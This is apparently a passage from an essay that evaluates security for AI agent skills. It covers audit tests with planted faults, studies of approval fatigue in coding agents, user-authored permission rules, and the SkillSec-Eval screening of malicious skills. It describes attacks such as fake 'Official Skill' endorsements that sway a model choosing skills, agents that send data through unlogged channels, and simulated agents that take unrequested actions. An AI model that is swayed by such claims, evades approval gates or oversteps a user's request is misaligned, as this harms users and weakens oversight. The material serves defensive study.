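The last run passes because the test ignores what a message contains. It would also pass if someone had changed the bank details in every invoice. Metere acknowledges this limit. He also notes cases where an agent reads data and sends it through a channel that neither list records, and where an attacker changes the same target at the same time as the agent.

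At the declared and tested levels, the runtime no longer shows the user each message before it goes out, so she also loses her best chance to notice the wrong invoice. A prompt that displayed the recipient and the attachment side by side might have helped her catch the mistake.

The test is a strange basis for calling a skill tested, because neither list is compared with the manifest. If a skill did something its manifest doesn't mention, and the runtime approved and logged it, the lists would still match. A pass shows that the log is accurate. Metere describes the test as checking whether the approval gate worked, which seems right. Evidence about the skill's own behavior has to come from the reviewer's declaration or from other tests.

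### Two experiments with planted faults

In his first experiment, Metere simulated groups of two to eight agents that tried to delete and alter files. He ran each of 27 setups 200 times without a fault and 200 times with each of four planted faults, for a total of 27,000 runs. The faults were a change that bypassed the gate, a false log entry, an action that silently failed, and an action on the wrong target. The audit test flagged every planted fault and none of the clean runs.

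Such a result is less impressive than it sounds because each fault makes the two lists differ by design, so a correct program should detect all of them. The runs show that the comparison works as written on up to 200 files, but not how often real attacks produce such a difference. The gate also approved every request in these runs, which confirms that a run full of approved deletions can pass.

The second experiment used 9,724 messages that ten families of language models wrote for the chat services Discord and Telegram. Of these, 4,816 were meant to be harmful.

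| Setup | Harmful messages caught | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0% | Not reported |
| Audit test and a scanner for sensitive data | 76.3% | 0.0% |
| The same, with a monitor of the agent's behavior | 80.2% | 0.6% |

Metere attributes the misses to the models, which sometimes refused to write an attack or wrote one with no real fault in it. He reports that the system caught every message that did contain a fault. That doesn't explain why the monitor caught almost 190 more of the supposedly harmful messages. Either those contained some harm that the audit test doesn't cover, or the monitor flagged messages with nothing wrong in them.

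Neither experiment included a review of a published skill. Metere works for Enclawed, which makes the software he tested, and nobody outside the company appears to have repeated the results.

### Do people read the prompts?

Metere's case for verification depends on the claim that people will soon approve everything without reading it if a runtime prompts them about every irreversible action. He offers no data of his own, but several studies of coding agents are relevant.

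Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the most direct test of human approval. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

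The decline supports Metere's argument, but fatigue can't be the whole explanation because testers already missed about 83% of the commands early on. They also had less to lose than ordinary users, since they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it published the study to explain why a classifier now reviews commands by default. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

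Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone proves little, because most of the requests are probably harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, which is more telling. Some of those rejections will be matters of taste, but people clearly engage with a plan.

Developers' own accounts support this. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. They did this most often for internet and outside-service access (36%) and least often for reading secrets (21%). Invoice-mailer needs both kinds of access. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of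 a security incident or worrying practice were more likely to do so than those who didn't (70% against 43%).

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found somewhat more caution. Of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 77% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. People save their attention for riskier requests, which is a good reason for a runtime to separate reversible actions from irreversible ones.

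Some prompts also contain too little information, even for a careful reader. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code is in the script. Likewise, a user could carefully read all 40 prompts to run `send.py` and still not learn where the script sends the invoices.

### Whether fewer prompts help

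The weak point in Metere's argument is the assumption that people will read prompts more carefully when there are fewer of them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested something close to this with 113 people from outside the software industry. The participants supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request, such as reading private messages or buying travel insurance.

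One group approved or refused every action. Another first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

| | Asked every time | Own rules |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.9 |
| Prompts about unrequested actions that people approved | 40.3% | 66.8% |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 39.6% |

The people with fewer prompts approved more of what they should have refused. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. They may also have assumed that anything still reaching them had passed some kind of filter, though Yan's data can't show that.

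This doesn't refute Metere. The session took about 11 minutes, probably too short for much fatigue to build up, and an unwanted $12 insurance policy is much less serious than a stolen key. Yan also added participants to the group with rules after random assignment had ended. In Metere's scheme, a reviewer settles routine decisions in advance, which Yan's participants mostly declined to do. Still, the study suggests that the number of prompts is a poor measure of safety. A simulation in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) similarly suggests that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are the ones that matter, though its model of fatigue is assumed rather than measured.

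For invoice-mailer, one good approval prompt would probably work better than 40 prompts or none. Before any messages go out, the runtime could show the user a table of the 40 recipients, amounts and attachments. The user would then have a fair chance of noticing that B's invoice is about to go to C. The runtime would have to build the table from the actual messages, not from what send.py reports.

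### Combined checks in SkillSec-Eval

A registry can also combine several checks before it admits a skill. Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Agent Skill Security*, present SkillSec-Eval, a set of tests built around 327 harmless public skills and malicious ones that they generated. One experiment compared three ways of screening new skills:

| Screening method | Malicious skills admitted | Harmless skills rejected |
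|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 52.9% | 0% |
| Language model only | 42.9% | 20% |
| Both | 7.9% | 20% |

The rules cover signatures, hashes, version history and known dangerous patterns. The language model checks whether a skill's instructions fit its description and permissions. If the two methods had missed skills independently of each other, about 23% would have got past both (0.529 × 0.429). The actual figure is much lower because the methods catch different problems. The rules can detect a missing signature, which a model that reads only the text can't, while the model can detect a misleading description in a skill with a valid signature. However, the screening also rejects one in five harmless skills, in every case because of the model.

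Another experiment shows why a program must be able to verify a review. When a malicious skill's description included an invented endorsement, such as "Official Skill", the model choosing among skills picked it for 45.6% of requests. After a filter removed such claims, the figure fell to 8.7%. Without a filter, writing "reviewed by Ames & Rowe" in the description might help an attacker about as much as a real attestation would.

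Badhe and Tiwari tested each defense separately, with different attacks, so their results can't be multiplied to give a figure for all the defenses together. They conclude that removing any one defense leaves gaps that the others can't reliably fill. This is plausible, but they didn't test the full chain with one defense removed.

In the test, repeating the checks for every update caught 92.5% of malicious updates, which would otherwise have inherited the trust given to the first version. It also rejected 37% of harmless updates, often because a developer had reorganized the instructions. If the system wrongly rejected invoice-mailer 1.0.1, customers would keep receiving each other's invoices until a person reviewed and approved the update.
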